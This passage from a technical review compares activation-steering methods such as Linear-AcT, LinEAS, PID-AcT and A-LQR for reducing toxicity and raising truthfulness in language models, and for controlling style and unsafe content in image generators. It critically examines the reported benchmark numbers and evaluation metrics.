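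Gemma2-2B produced about half as much toxic text with LinEAS as with Linear-AcT. LinEAS also did better on the two Qwen models, but by a smaller margin. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better on both prompt sets, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by less than 1 point on every model and raised Wikipedia perplexity by at most 0.67.

Each method in this table edits the type of layer that suited it best. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues applied both methods to the output projections of the attention blocks, LinEAS no longer had a clear lead on RealToxicityPrompts, and on Gemma2-2B it did worse than Linear-AcT (2.10% against 1.60%). On TET, it still did better than Linear-AcT by about 2 to 3 points for the other three models. On normalization layers, LinEAS did better for all four models, and Linear-AcT raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity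 from 4.30% to 5.62%. Joint training seems to help most at layers where fitting one layer at a time works poorly.

The gap between LinEAS and Linear-AcT also narrows with more data. With 1,024 sentences per side, the two were within 0.3 points of each other on RealToxicityPrompts for every model, and LinEAS had a clear lead on TET only on Gemma2-2B. ITI-C beat both on that model, with 0.30% on RealToxicityPrompts and 2.68% on TET. The preprint's caption for these results describes a large lead for LinEAS on TET, which is inconsistent with the numbers below it.

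In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues call LinEAS "competitive" with methods that have the same kind of access as the adapter in the last row. That description is fair for RealToxicityPrompts on the two smaller models. On TET, the adapter left 37 to 58% fewer toxic continuations than LinEAS on every model except Gemma2-2B. But training against a classifier can teach a model to avoid whatever that classifier detects while still producing other toxic text. A score from a second classifier would help show whether that happened here, but the comparison doesn't include one.

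Instructing the models to avoid toxic text worked less well than steering them. Putting "Continue the text in a non-toxic way" before each prompt raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models, including Qwen-7B, where it rose from 3.92% to 6.80%.

With the sparsity penalty, LinEAS kept toxicity on Qwen-7B about as low as without it, while editing about 1% of the units (roughly 1,000 of 100,000). This result is an average over three runs, and a repeat with 1,024 sentences gave similar results when editing 1 to 5% of the units. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues show these results only for Qwen-7B, so other models may need more units edited.

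### Whether rescaling helps

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT differ only in the slope, so comparing them shows the effect of rescaling. In the AcT experiment, rescaling barely changed toxicity, with the two methods' rates differing by at most 0.16 points on each type of layer. Linear-AcT had higher Wikipedia perplexity in four of the five comparisons and the same perplexity in the fifth.

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with ten runs per method. They fitted each map to all layers at once and, separately, to one layer at a time. They also tested their own PID-AcT, which adds integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT.

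| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AcT, all layers at once | 1.12% | 5.20% | 1.78% | 6.56% |
| Linear-AcT, all layers at once | 0.95% | 5.37% | 1.87% | 6.55% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% | 3.23% | 1.21% | 5.09% |
| Linear-AcT, layer by layer | 1.00% | 4.13% | 1.68% | 6.47% |
| PID-AcT, layer by layer | 0.51% | 2.90% | 0.72% | 4.36% |

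The two maps performed about equally when fitted all at once. When they were fitted layer by layer, Mean-AcT, the plain shift, did better on both models, and a second judge, QVQ-72B-Preview, ranked them in the same order. Mean-AcT's advantage in the judges' counts is too large to be chance, at least on Llama3-8B.

Layer-by-layer fitting helped Mean-AcT much more here than in the original AcT experiment. This may be because Nguyen and colleagues apply the earlier maps only to the source samples, so each later shift corrects only the remaining difference between source and target. The formula in the AcT paper applies the earlier maps to the target samples too. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments may differ in other ways.

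PID-AcT had the lowest toxicity in the table. It reduced toxicity on both models by a factor of about 8 as measured by the classifier, but only by factors of 4.6 and 3.4 as measured by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues incorrectly write that the factor was about 8 on both measures. Their results for ActAdd, AurA and ITI-C match the AcT paper's to the last digit, so they probably did not rerun these methods.

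Skifstad and colleagues provide the widest comparison, with six models and five runs of 1,000 prompts each. They tuned every method to reduce toxicity while keeping the output varied. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a RoBERTa classifier labeled toxic, with Mistral-7B's perplexity on the output in parentheses. Their own method, A-LQR, uses optimal control to choose each correction.

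| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | PID-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 0.18 (31.9) | 3.10 (10.1) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.92 (8.8) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.04 (23.0) | 0.62 (10.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.72 (7.9) | 1.04 (7.5) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.12 (8.4) |
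| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.78 (8.0) | 1.20 (8.1) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.14 (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.64 (10.0) | 0.78 (8.9) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.12 (9.0) |

Mean-AcT left less toxicity than Linear-AcT on five of the six models. On two of them, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the lower toxicity means little because output perplexity rose so much that the text was probably damaged. On the two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B, Mean-AcT had a modest lead at similar perplexity. On Qwen-2.5-14B, it failed, leaving slightly more toxicity than no steering. PID-AcT, which is built on Mean-AcT's shift, also failed on that model. PID-AcT outperformed Mean-AcT in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, but that advantage largely disappears in this table.

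The three papers contain no evidence that rescaling removes more toxicity than a shift that works properly. One possible reason is that toxicity depends mostly on the average change to the activations. Both maps send the source mean to the target mean, so if they apply to every activation, they change source-text activations by the same amount on average at the first edited layer. Rescaling affects only how the change varies between activations. It may still make steering more reliable, because Linear-AcT kept output perplexity within about 13% of its original value on all six models, though it left most of the toxicity in place on Llama-3.2-1B. Some of these differences could come from tuning the methods separately, which may have given their edits different strengths.

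A-LQR reduced toxicity to 0.18% or less on all six models. Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but a few toxic continuations can change such factors substantially. A rate of 0.12% means six toxic continuations out of 5,000, and three more would cut the factor by a third. A-LQR had higher output perplexity than Linear-AcT on every model. On Qwen-2.5-3B, its perplexity was more than double that of the unsteered model, which Skifstad and colleagues could not explain.

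Results for the same method also differ between papers. With Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, 0.56% of continuations were toxic in the original experiment, 1.00% in the layer-by-layer runs of Nguyen and colleagues, 0.92% in those of Skifstad and colleagues, and 1.60% when the method was fitted to 32 sentences. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between methods, so methods can only be compared reliably within one paper.

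### What the toxicity scores can miss

A method can lower toxicity by breaking the model, since random words contain no insults. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues saw this when they applied CAA, which adds a difference of means, to all layers of DeepSeek-7B. Only 0.07% of the model's continuations on RealToxicityPrompts were toxic, but its perplexity on Wikipedia exceeded 1,000 and its MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, about the level of guessing. The researchers mark such results as invalid and leave them out of their comparison.

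The AcT paper's main safeguard is a limit on Wikipedia perplexity. This measures how well the steered model predicts existing text, so Rodríguez and colleagues also measured the fluency and variety of the text it generates. For variety they used Self-BLEU, which scores how much the generated texts overlap with one another. It was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI-C, so none of the methods made the output much more repetitive. The main LinEAS comparison reports Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, but not the perplexity of the text the steered model generates.

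Skifstad and colleagues measured variety with Dist-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. Their results show why no single check is enough. On Llama-3.2-1B, Mean-AcT lowered Dist-2 from 0.65 to 0.30, a sign of heavy repetition. Another of their baselines, a PID controller that measures the error while the model runs, made the output of Qwen-2.5-3B nearly random. Perplexity rose from 9 to 376, but Dist-2 also rose, from 0.67 to 0.84, because near-random text is very varied. Toxicity fell to a respectable 0.66% and MMLU hardly changed, so only perplexity showed the damage.

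Skifstad and colleagues say they selected results whose perplexity stayed within an acceptable margin of the unsteered model's, but this result does not seem to have met that condition.

Perplexity on Wikipedia also measures how much steering worsens the model's predictions on non-toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tries to reduce this degradation by adapting the steering strength to the input.

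LinEAS may also share a problem that Makarov found with clustered maps, whose advantage on Gemma mostly disappeared under classifiers trained on other data. LinEAS was fitted on Jigsaw comments, which developers often use to train toxicity classifiers.

The four papers only partly address this. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues added the TET prompts but used the same classifier. Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on Jigsaw comments, using vectors from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity fell from 7.18% to 0.24% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.92% to 0.58% on Qwen-2.5-3B. This shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but not whether it would hold under another kind of classifier.

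The best check on the classifier's results comes from language models, which the AcT paper and Nguyen and colleagues used as judges. The judges' scores also show that toxicity fell, but by much less than the classifier suggests. In the AcT experiment, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity on Gemma2-2B by a factor of 7.5 according to the classifier but 3.2 according to the judge, and on Llama3-8B by 4.3 and 2.2 respectively. For PID-AcT on Gemma2-2B, the classifier gives a factor of 8.2, while the two judges give 4.6 and 4.2. One explanation is that steering removes obvious abuse more thoroughly than subtler hostility, which the judges may be more likely to flag. The judges can also make mistakes, and none of these figures comes from human readers.

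Most of the models are also small, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Skifstad and colleagues tested a few methods on two larger ones, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Linear-AcT lowered toxicity only from 3.72% to 3.14% on the Qwen model, but from 5.64% to 2.44% on the Llama model. A-LQR lowered it to 0.22% and 1.12%, respectively. Linear-AcT's weak result on Qwen2.5-32B may be due to poor settings rather than size, since the method did well on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Skifstad and colleagues did not test Mean-AcT on either larger model, and the largest models in the LinEAS toxicity tests have about seven billion parameters.

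## Inducing concepts and truthful answers

Besides reducing toxicity, transport maps can add a property to a model's text, such as a topic or a preference for true answers. When a map adds a property, its source distribution comes from ordinary text and its target distribution from text with that property.

### Seven everyday concepts

Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make Gemma2-2B write about football, clouds, babies, churches, books, flowers and balloons. For each concept, they took 700 sentences that contain it and 700 about other concepts from OneSec, a dataset that labels the senses of words. They fitted AcT's maps at the type of normalization layer that had worked best for reducing toxicity, then generated 500 texts at each steering strength. When adding a concept, they moved every activation, including those outside the range of the source samples.

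Llama3-8B-instruct judged whether each text referred to the concept. Its prompt included a dictionary definition and a note that a text could refer to the concept without naming it. The definition of "cloud", for example, describes a mass of water or ice particles, so a text about cloud computing shouldn't count.

At full strength, Linear-AcT reached a median concept presence of 0.87, meaning the judge found the concept in 87% of the texts. The perplexity of the texts under Mistral-7B was 8.5. ITI-C did about as well on both measures at its best strength, so Linear-AcT's advantage in this test is that its default strength worked without a search.

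The published examples show how the text changes with steering strength. Without steering, the model continues "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man who lives alone in a forest and gathers mushrooms. With the football maps at half strength, the story is about a kind woman called Sarah who plays soccer with her friends on Saturday mornings. At full strength, the model drops the story and describes a time when people could watch football only on television, then the history of the game in England.

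The flower maps have a similar effect. At half strength the old man grows flowers, and at full strength the text reads like a botany book. The target sentences probably differ from the others in style as well as topic, and the maps carry over both. With the cloud maps at full strength, the text wrongly places Bermuda in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. Neither concept presence nor perplexity directly penalizes a text for abandoning its story or making a false statement, so the 87% figure is a poor measure of the texts' quality.

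### Choosing the true answer

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model receives six sample questions with answers before each question. The evaluation computes how likely the model is to produce each listed answer and counts the most likely one as its choice. MC1 is the percentage of questions for which that choice is the one correct answer. MC2 allows several true answers and measures the share of the probability that falls on them.

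Rodríguez and colleagues tested several types of layer and reported the best one for each method. They also measured performance on MMLU to check that the maps had not overfitted TruthfulQA.

| Model and method | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 21.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| ITI-C | 24.5% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 40.2% | 51.5% |
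| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 25.5% | 40.3% | 65.4% |
| ITI-C | 30.1% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 32.9% | 48.2% | 64.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 33.2% | 48.7% | 64.8% |

With Linear-AcT, Gemma2-2B chose the true answer on about 40 more questions and Llama3-8B on about 63 more. Their MMLU scores fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points, respectively. The comparison with ITI-C is fair in one respect, because Rodríguez and colleagues set its strength so that it lost about as much on MMLU as AcT or less. Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by roughly eight questions on Gemma2-2B and three on Llama3-8B, so rescaling adds little here, as with toxicity.

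The gains depend heavily on which layers the maps edit. These are the MC1 scores for Gemma2-2B, which starts at 21.1%:

| Edited layers | ITI-C | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All normalization layers | 23.9% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Only those after attention and MLP layers | 23.2% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Attention | 23.2% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| MLP | 24.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% |

AcT did better than ITI-C only when it edited every normalization layer. Editing the layers that had worked best against toxicity improved Linear-AcT's truthfulness score by only 1.4 points. On the MLP layers of Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT raised MC1 by about one point and lowered MMLU by more than four, while ITI-C raised MC1 by almost five. In the toxicity tests, by contrast, ITI-C's results depended more on the type of layer. Reporting only the best layer type favors a method whose results vary a lot between types, and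 a developer with a new task would have to search for the right layers.

A higher MC1 score shows that steering made true answers more likely relative to popular false ones. The small drop in MMLU suggests that this didn't come from better general knowledge. After steering, Llama3-8B still ranked a false answer highest on two thirds of the questions. The test also supplies the true answer, so it can't show whether the model would produce that answer without seeing it. When writing freely, a model can avoid the question, or give a true answer and then add something false.

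MC1 is an even less direct measure of honesty. Honest people say what they believe, even when they are mistaken, and MC1 doesn't measure what the model believes. A model can choose a false answer because it has absorbed a misconception, which is an error but not a lie. It can also choose a true answer because of how the answer is worded. The prompt already encourages some caution, since one of its six sample answers declines to comment on a nonsensical question. If true answers in the dataset tend to be more cautious than false ones, a map that favors cautious wording would raise the MC1 score without making the model more honest.

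In the comparison by Dalili and colleagues, CAA improved Llama 3.1 8B's truthfulness score more than twice as much as Linear-AcT did. The two experiments differ in model, layers and scoring, but Linear-AcT's lead on multiple-choice questions doesn't extend to every test of truthfulness.

### Combining two concepts

A user may want two properties at once, such as a story about an elephant set at night. Combining separately fitted maps would avoid the tedium of fitting a new one for every combination. In the LinEAS preprint, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested this with five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They had Gemma2-27B write 50 sentences for each concept and 50 about generic situations, which served as the source for every map. For every pair of concepts, they applied one map after the other at each edited unit.

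Two pure shifts simply add up, in either order. With rescaling, the second map also changes what the first one did. Let m_a be a unit's mean on generic text, m₁ and m₂ its means on text about the two concepts, and ω₂ the slope of the second map. An activation that starts at m_a goes to m₁ and then to

T₂(m₁) = m₂ + ω₂(m₁ − m_a).

The second map therefore multiplies the first concept's displacement by ω₂. If the three means are 0, 2 and 1 and ω₂ is 0.5, the activation ends at 2, whereas two shifts would take it to 3. The second map is also applied to activations that differ from the generic ones used to fit it, and this mismatch can grow from layer to layer.

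The steered Gemma2-2B wrote 200 texts that began with "Once upon a time", and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts appeared. With a single map, Linear-AcT produced the target concept in 82% of texts and LinEAS without the sparsity penalty in 73%. With two maps, LinEAS with the sparsity penalty produced both concepts in 19% of texts, compared with only 1.3% for Linear-AcT. Either concept appeared in about 52% of texts with LinEAS and 17% with Linear-AcT, so adding a second Linear-AcT map usually removed the effect of the first as well.

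Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues expected sparse maps trained across all layers to combine well because such maps disturb the model less. But sparsity explains only a small part of the result, since LinEAS produced both concepts in 16% of texts even without the sparsity penalty. Most of the improvement must come from other differences between LinEAS and Linear-AcT, such as joint training.

Even the better result is modest. If two LinEAS maps worked independently and each succeeded 73% of the time, both concepts would appear in about 53% of texts. Asking the model to include both concepts worked in 17% of texts, almost as often as steering. This is a weak version of prompting, because Gemma2-2B is a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

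### Low scores on AxBench

When a model continues a story opening, it can freely change the subject. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, in which the steered model has to answer a user's instruction and also include a concept that may be unrelated to it. One example pairs advice on looking after a wooden table with the concept of number formatting. The steered models are Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT, versions of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions.

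The main set has 500 concepts. They come from automatically written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into many features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas.

GPT-4o-mini gives each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

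3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets nothing.

This makes the averages easy to misread. A response without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so if the average over all responses is s, the share of responses without a zero is between s/2 and s.

Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Linear-AcT on this benchmark as a baseline for their own method, FLAS. For each concept, they fitted a map to 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it, averaging activations over each response's tokens. One version edits only layer 20 and the other edits every layer. They tried 11 strengths between 0.2 and 4 for each concept and chose the one that performed best on five instructions.

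| Method | Gemma-2-2B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Linear-AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Linear-AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The score of 0.187 means that only 9 to 19% of responses scored above zero. The rest failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. Editing all layers raised the score slightly on the smaller model and lowered it on the larger one. Jin and colleagues took the scores for prompting, ReFT-r1, the difference of means and the sparse autoencoder from earlier work, so small gaps between these and Linear-AcT mean little, but Linear-AcT clearly did no better than the difference of means.

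Steering can clearly do much better on this task. ReFT-r1 adds a single learned vector at one layer, with a size that depends on the activations. Wu and colleagues train it both to make the example responses more likely and to detect the concept. FLAS is a small network that takes a written description of the concept as input and moves each activation in three steps. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, which gave it a large advantage in data.

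ReFT-r1 is trained on the text itself rather than to match activations, but that training objective alone can't explain its success. Wu and colleagues also trained a fixed vector to make the same responses more likely, and it scored only 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller model.

### Two very different results

Linear-AcT put the concept into 87% of texts in the first experiment, but on AxBench at most 19% of its responses on the smaller model and 27% on the larger one scored above zero. Part of the gap arises because the first experiment measured only whether the concept was present, whereas AxBench also requires a relevant answer. The football text at full strength abandoned its story, which was not penalized in the first experiment. On AxBench, a response that abandoned the user's question in the same way would score zero.

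The task and the model make the concept harder to add as well. An instruction already determines what most of the answer should be about, and an instruction-tuned model is trained to follow it. Many of the concepts, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", are also vaguer than a balloon or a church.

GPT-4o-mini may also be a stricter judge than Llama3-8B-instruct, the judge in the AcT experiment. In the wooden table example, the prompted model compared careful cleaning to the precise digits of a number, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 0 for the concept. Llama3-8B-instruct only had to answer yes or no, so it might have accepted a similarly loose reference.

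The amount of data is a less likely explanation. Jin and colleagues used 72 examples per side instead of 700, but with only 50, Linear-AcT produced single concepts in 82% of texts in the LinEAS preprint. The kind of data may matter more. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the responses that contain the concept, while the model to be steered writes the ones that don't. The responses without the concept also answer the same mix of text, code and math instructions for every concept. A transport map is fitted to reproduce every difference between these two sets, including GPT-4o-mini's writing style. The difference of means has the same problem, which may be one reason it also scores poorly.

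The choice of layers could also have hurt Linear-AcT's results. Rodríguez and colleagues edited normalization layers and fitted the maps one layer at a time. Jin and colleagues edited the outputs of whole transformer blocks, and they don't mention refitting later maps after switching on earlier ones. Without refitting, the shifts can accumulate across layers, which might explain why editing every layer hurt the larger model. Layer 20 may not be the best single layer either. On the smaller model, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20.

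Results on this benchmark can depend heavily on the setup. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165 in the original tests, far below the 0.615 of LoRA adapters, but they came close to the LoRA result when Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled the features with a supervised procedure. Linear-AcT might also improve with better-matched examples and other layers, but the experiments described here don't vary these factors one at a time. Running Linear-AcT on AxBench instructions with concepts such as football, at the normalization layers, would show how much of the gap comes from the setup and how much from having to answer a question at the same time.

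## Controlling style and content in generated images

A user can ask an image generator for a sketch, but cannot easily ask for a picture that looks only slightly like one. A prompt that ends with "without a pink elephant" often produces a pink elephant. Rodríguez and colleagues tried AcT on both problems.

### Applying a map across an image

AcT treats positions in an image as it treats tokens in a language model. If a layer computes a 64-by-64 grid of activations for each unit, AcT fits the unit's line to averages over all 4,096 positions, then applies that line to the activation at each position separately.

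Rodríguez and colleagues tested two models that need only four denoising steps per image. The first was a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which removes noise with a convolutional network called a UNet. They edited all of the UNet's normalization layers. The second, FLUX.1 schnell, uses a transformer. They edited the outputs of most of the transformer's blocks but skipped the last ones, because edits close to the output tended to spoil the image.

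Averaging activations over positions suits a style better than an object. A watercolor style covers the whole image, but an elephant may fill only 5% of it. If a unit's activation is 10 higher on the elephant, the average rises by only 0.5. A shift fitted to the averages then lowers every position by 0.5, although the elephant's positions would need to fall by 10. AcT's default range limit for removals may also leave the elephant's activations unchanged. The maps may still work if the word "elephant" affects activations all over the image, for example before the animal has taken shape.

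### Measuring style and content with CLIP

The experiments rely on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI. One turns an image into a vector u, and the other turns a text into a vector v. Their training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the text describes the image. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

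The papers use it in three ways:

- Style presence is the share of images that CLIP assigns to a description such as "A picture of a watercolor" when the alternative is "A picture of something". The same test can detect an object.
- CLIPScore is the cosine between an image and a text. In the AcT experiments the text is the original caption without any style words, so a high score means that the content has survived. In the LinEAS experiments the text is the style prompt, so a high score means a strong style.
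- IMGScore is the cosine between the steered image and the unsteered one.

Even a good caption scores far below 1. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to stop image models from generating unsafe content. In their tests, two unsteered models averaged 0.33 and 0.35, and the score was about 0.07 when steering reduced the images to noise.

Style presence is a crude measure because the alternative, "something", is so weak. A picture with a faint neon glow may count as cyberpunk as much as a complete neon city does, and an ugly picture counts as much as a good one. SDXL also encodes its prompts with CLIP's text network, so the generator and the test may fail in the same ways. Rodríguez and colleagues used a different text encoder for FLUX, which reduces this problem.

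### Adding a style

Rodríguez and colleagues took 2,048 captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. They used a language model to write lists of tags for six styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolor. The plain captions provided the source activations, and the same captions with style tags added provided the target activations. They then generated images for 512 other captions.

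On SDXL, Linear-AcT at full strength raised style presence from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. For example, an unsteered score of 0.35 would fall to 0.28, still far above the level of noise. Some of the loss may come from the style itself, because a caption written for a photograph may fit a drawing of the same scene less well.

The tags change content as well as style. Those for impressionism include water lilies, haystacks and Rouen Cathedral, and those for cyberpunk include androids and rain-soaked streets. A map that reproduces the difference between the two sets of activations will therefore transfer some content along with the style, much as the flower maps made a language model write like a botany book.

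ITI-C also produced the styles once Rodríguez and colleagues adapted it to images and tuned its strength. In their published examples, it tends to exaggerate the style and distort the scene. Its art nouveau pictures from SDXL are noisy, and it fails to produce cyberpunk in any of the three FLUX scenes shown. Linear-AcT has only a weak effect in some FLUX scenes, such as a watercolor of a cat in a sink.

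Mean-AcT, which shifts activations without rescaling them, fails to produce art nouveau in two of the three SDXL scenes. Rescaling may therefore matter more for image style than for toxicity, where it made little difference. But this evidence comes from a few pictures chosen by AcT's developers, who did not ask other people to rate them.

### Removing an unwanted object

SDXL lets users list unwanted things in a separate "negative prompt", but this doesn't work reliably. Rodríguez and colleagues show cases in which SDXL and the later Stable Diffusion 3 drew a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear that both the main and negative prompts had excluded.

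To remove these objects with AcT, they again started with 2,048 captions. The source prompts were the captions with additions such as "featuring a pink elephant", and the target prompts were the captions alone. The 512 test prompts instead included a denial that the object was there, such as "And a pink elephant is missing." after a description of a plate of food. The fitting data contained no such denials, so the maps can work only if the model processes a denial much like a request, as the unwanted elephants suggest it does.

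On both models, the objects appeared less often with AcT than with ITI-C at a similar level of fidelity to the caption. On SDXL, even at its best strength, ITI-C did not remove gorillas, and it blurred the images from which it was meant to remove an elephant. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that ITI-C fails at this task.

The FLUX examples are less favorable to AcT. Linear-AcT leaves a white bear in most of the scenes and a gorilla in one, while a strong ITI-C edit removes the objects, though some of these scenes were picked to show failures. Both methods also change other parts of the picture at high strengths. ITI-C's failure is therefore clear only on SDXL.

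### A small difference in score and a large one in preference

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compared LinEAS, which trains the maps of all layers together, with Linear-AcT on DMD2, a model that can generate an image in one step. They fitted both methods to 32 source and 32 target captions for each of the six styles except impressionism. The average CLIPScore for the style was 0.30 with LinEAS and 0.29 with Linear-AcT. The two methods kept the images about equally close to the unsteered ones.

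Ten people then compared images from LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI-C for 20 prompts in each of the five styles. They had to choose the image that best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the unsteered picture. They chose LinEAS 63% of the time, Linear-AcT 24% and ITI-C 12%.

The two results can both be right, because a vote records which method won a comparison but not by how much. If LinEAS were slightly better in every comparison, it would get every vote. Interpreting the scores also requires a baseline, the score of unsteered images. If that were 0.20, for example, the methods would have gained 0.10 and 0.09, which differ by about 10%.

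But the published pictures suggest that CLIP also fails to measure some qualities people care about. In a separate set of examples, Linear-AcT's robots are mostly dark blue and purple whatever the subject, and its imitations of children's paintings are blurry and shapeless. The LinEAS versions are sharper and more varied. A blurry picture in the right colors may match a style prompt almost as well as a good one, so a style presence of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the pictures are good.

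Only ten people took part, but LinEAS's lead of 39 percentage points is several times the reported variation of about 7 points. The vote doesn't show why people preferred LinEAS, since the question combined style, content and faithfulness, or whether LinEAS would still win with more data. Linear-AcT had 2,048 captions per side in the original experiment, and it can do badly with very few examples. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted it to 32 truthfulness examples, Gemma2-2B's MMLU score fell from 53 to 28. With 1,024 examples, it fell only to 51.

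### Clustered maps for style

Abdullaev and colleagues asked people to judge style and content separately. They compared CHaRS, their cluster-based method, with Linear-AcT on FLUX.1 [dev], a model related to the one in the AcT experiment. They fitted the maps to 512 captions and generated images for 60 others. In each comparison, 44 participants saw one image from each method and chose the better match.

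| Question | CHaRS | Linear-AcT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk style | 54.3% | 45.7% | 3.4 |
| Content of cyberpunk images | 59.8% | 40.2% | 3.2 |
| Sketch style | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.9 |
| Content of sketches | 63.1% | 36.9% | 4.5 |

CHaRS has a clear lead on sketches but only a narrow one on cyberpunk style. It also scores better on LPIPS, which measures how similar an image is to a reference image by comparing the features that a vision network computes for each. Lower values mean greater similarity. CHaRS scored 0.67 on cyberpunk and 0.69 on sketches, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for Linear-AcT. In both cases the difference is smaller than the variation between images.

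In the cyberpunk test, CHaRS also kept a CLIPScore above 0.26 as the style grew stronger, while Linear-AcT's score declined. However, such a score can fail to reflect large changes in content. In one example, the caption describes a man standing in front of some horses, and strong steering turns the horses into cars. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport, but the image no longer shows the horses that the caption describes.

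As in the toxicity experiments with CHaRS, the comparison doesn't include a plain difference-of-means baseline, so it can't show that the clusters caused the improvement.

### A gated map for unsafe images

Removing violence or nudity is harder than removing an elephant, because a developer has to leave the edit on for every user, and it may spoil harmless pictures. Chrabąszcz and colleagues designed Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT) to avoid this. It combines a nonlinear map with a gate that should apply the map only when the activations look unsafe.

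For training data, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 2,300 pairs of prompts covering 23 kinds of unsafe content. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, first plain and then with a swastika in the center. The prompts in a pair should differ only in the unsafe detail, so the researchers describe a filter that keeps pairs whose text embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7. But they report 2,300 pairs both before and after filtering, and one of their published pairs scores 0.684, so the filter may have removed few pairs, if any.

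At each edited layer, CAT averages the activation vectors over all positions to get z̄. It then replaces the vector z at each position with

z + α g(z̄)(T(z̄) − z̄),

where α is the strength, T is the map, and the gate g is 1 when open and 0 when closed. Every position gets the same push. The map therefore receives only averages, the kind of input it was trained on, which avoids AcT's mismatch between averages and single positions. The drawback is that a small unsafe detail may hardly change the average, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge.

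The map is T(z) = z + MLP(z), where the MLP is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Let z_u and z_s be the averages for the unsafe and safe prompts of a pair. Training minimizes

‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + r‖z_s − T(z_s)‖.

The first term trains the map to move unsafe activations to their safe partners. The second is a regularizer, weighted by r, that trains the map to leave safe activations unchanged. Despite its name, the method doesn't solve a transport problem, because the dataset supplies the pairs and the loss doesn't require the moved activations to have the same spread as the safe ones.

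Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried three gates:

- The box gate opens when every unit's average lies within the range seen on unsafe prompts. They attribute this rule to AcT, but AcT checks each unit separately and moves those that are in range.
- The two-class gate fits a Gaussian to the safe examples and another to the unsafe ones, and opens when the unsafe class is probable enough.
- The ellipsoid gate opens when (z̄ − μ_u)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z̄ − μ_u) is below a threshold, such as the 95th percentile for unsafe examples. Here μ_u is the unsafe mean and Σ is a stabilized estimate of the unsafe covariance.

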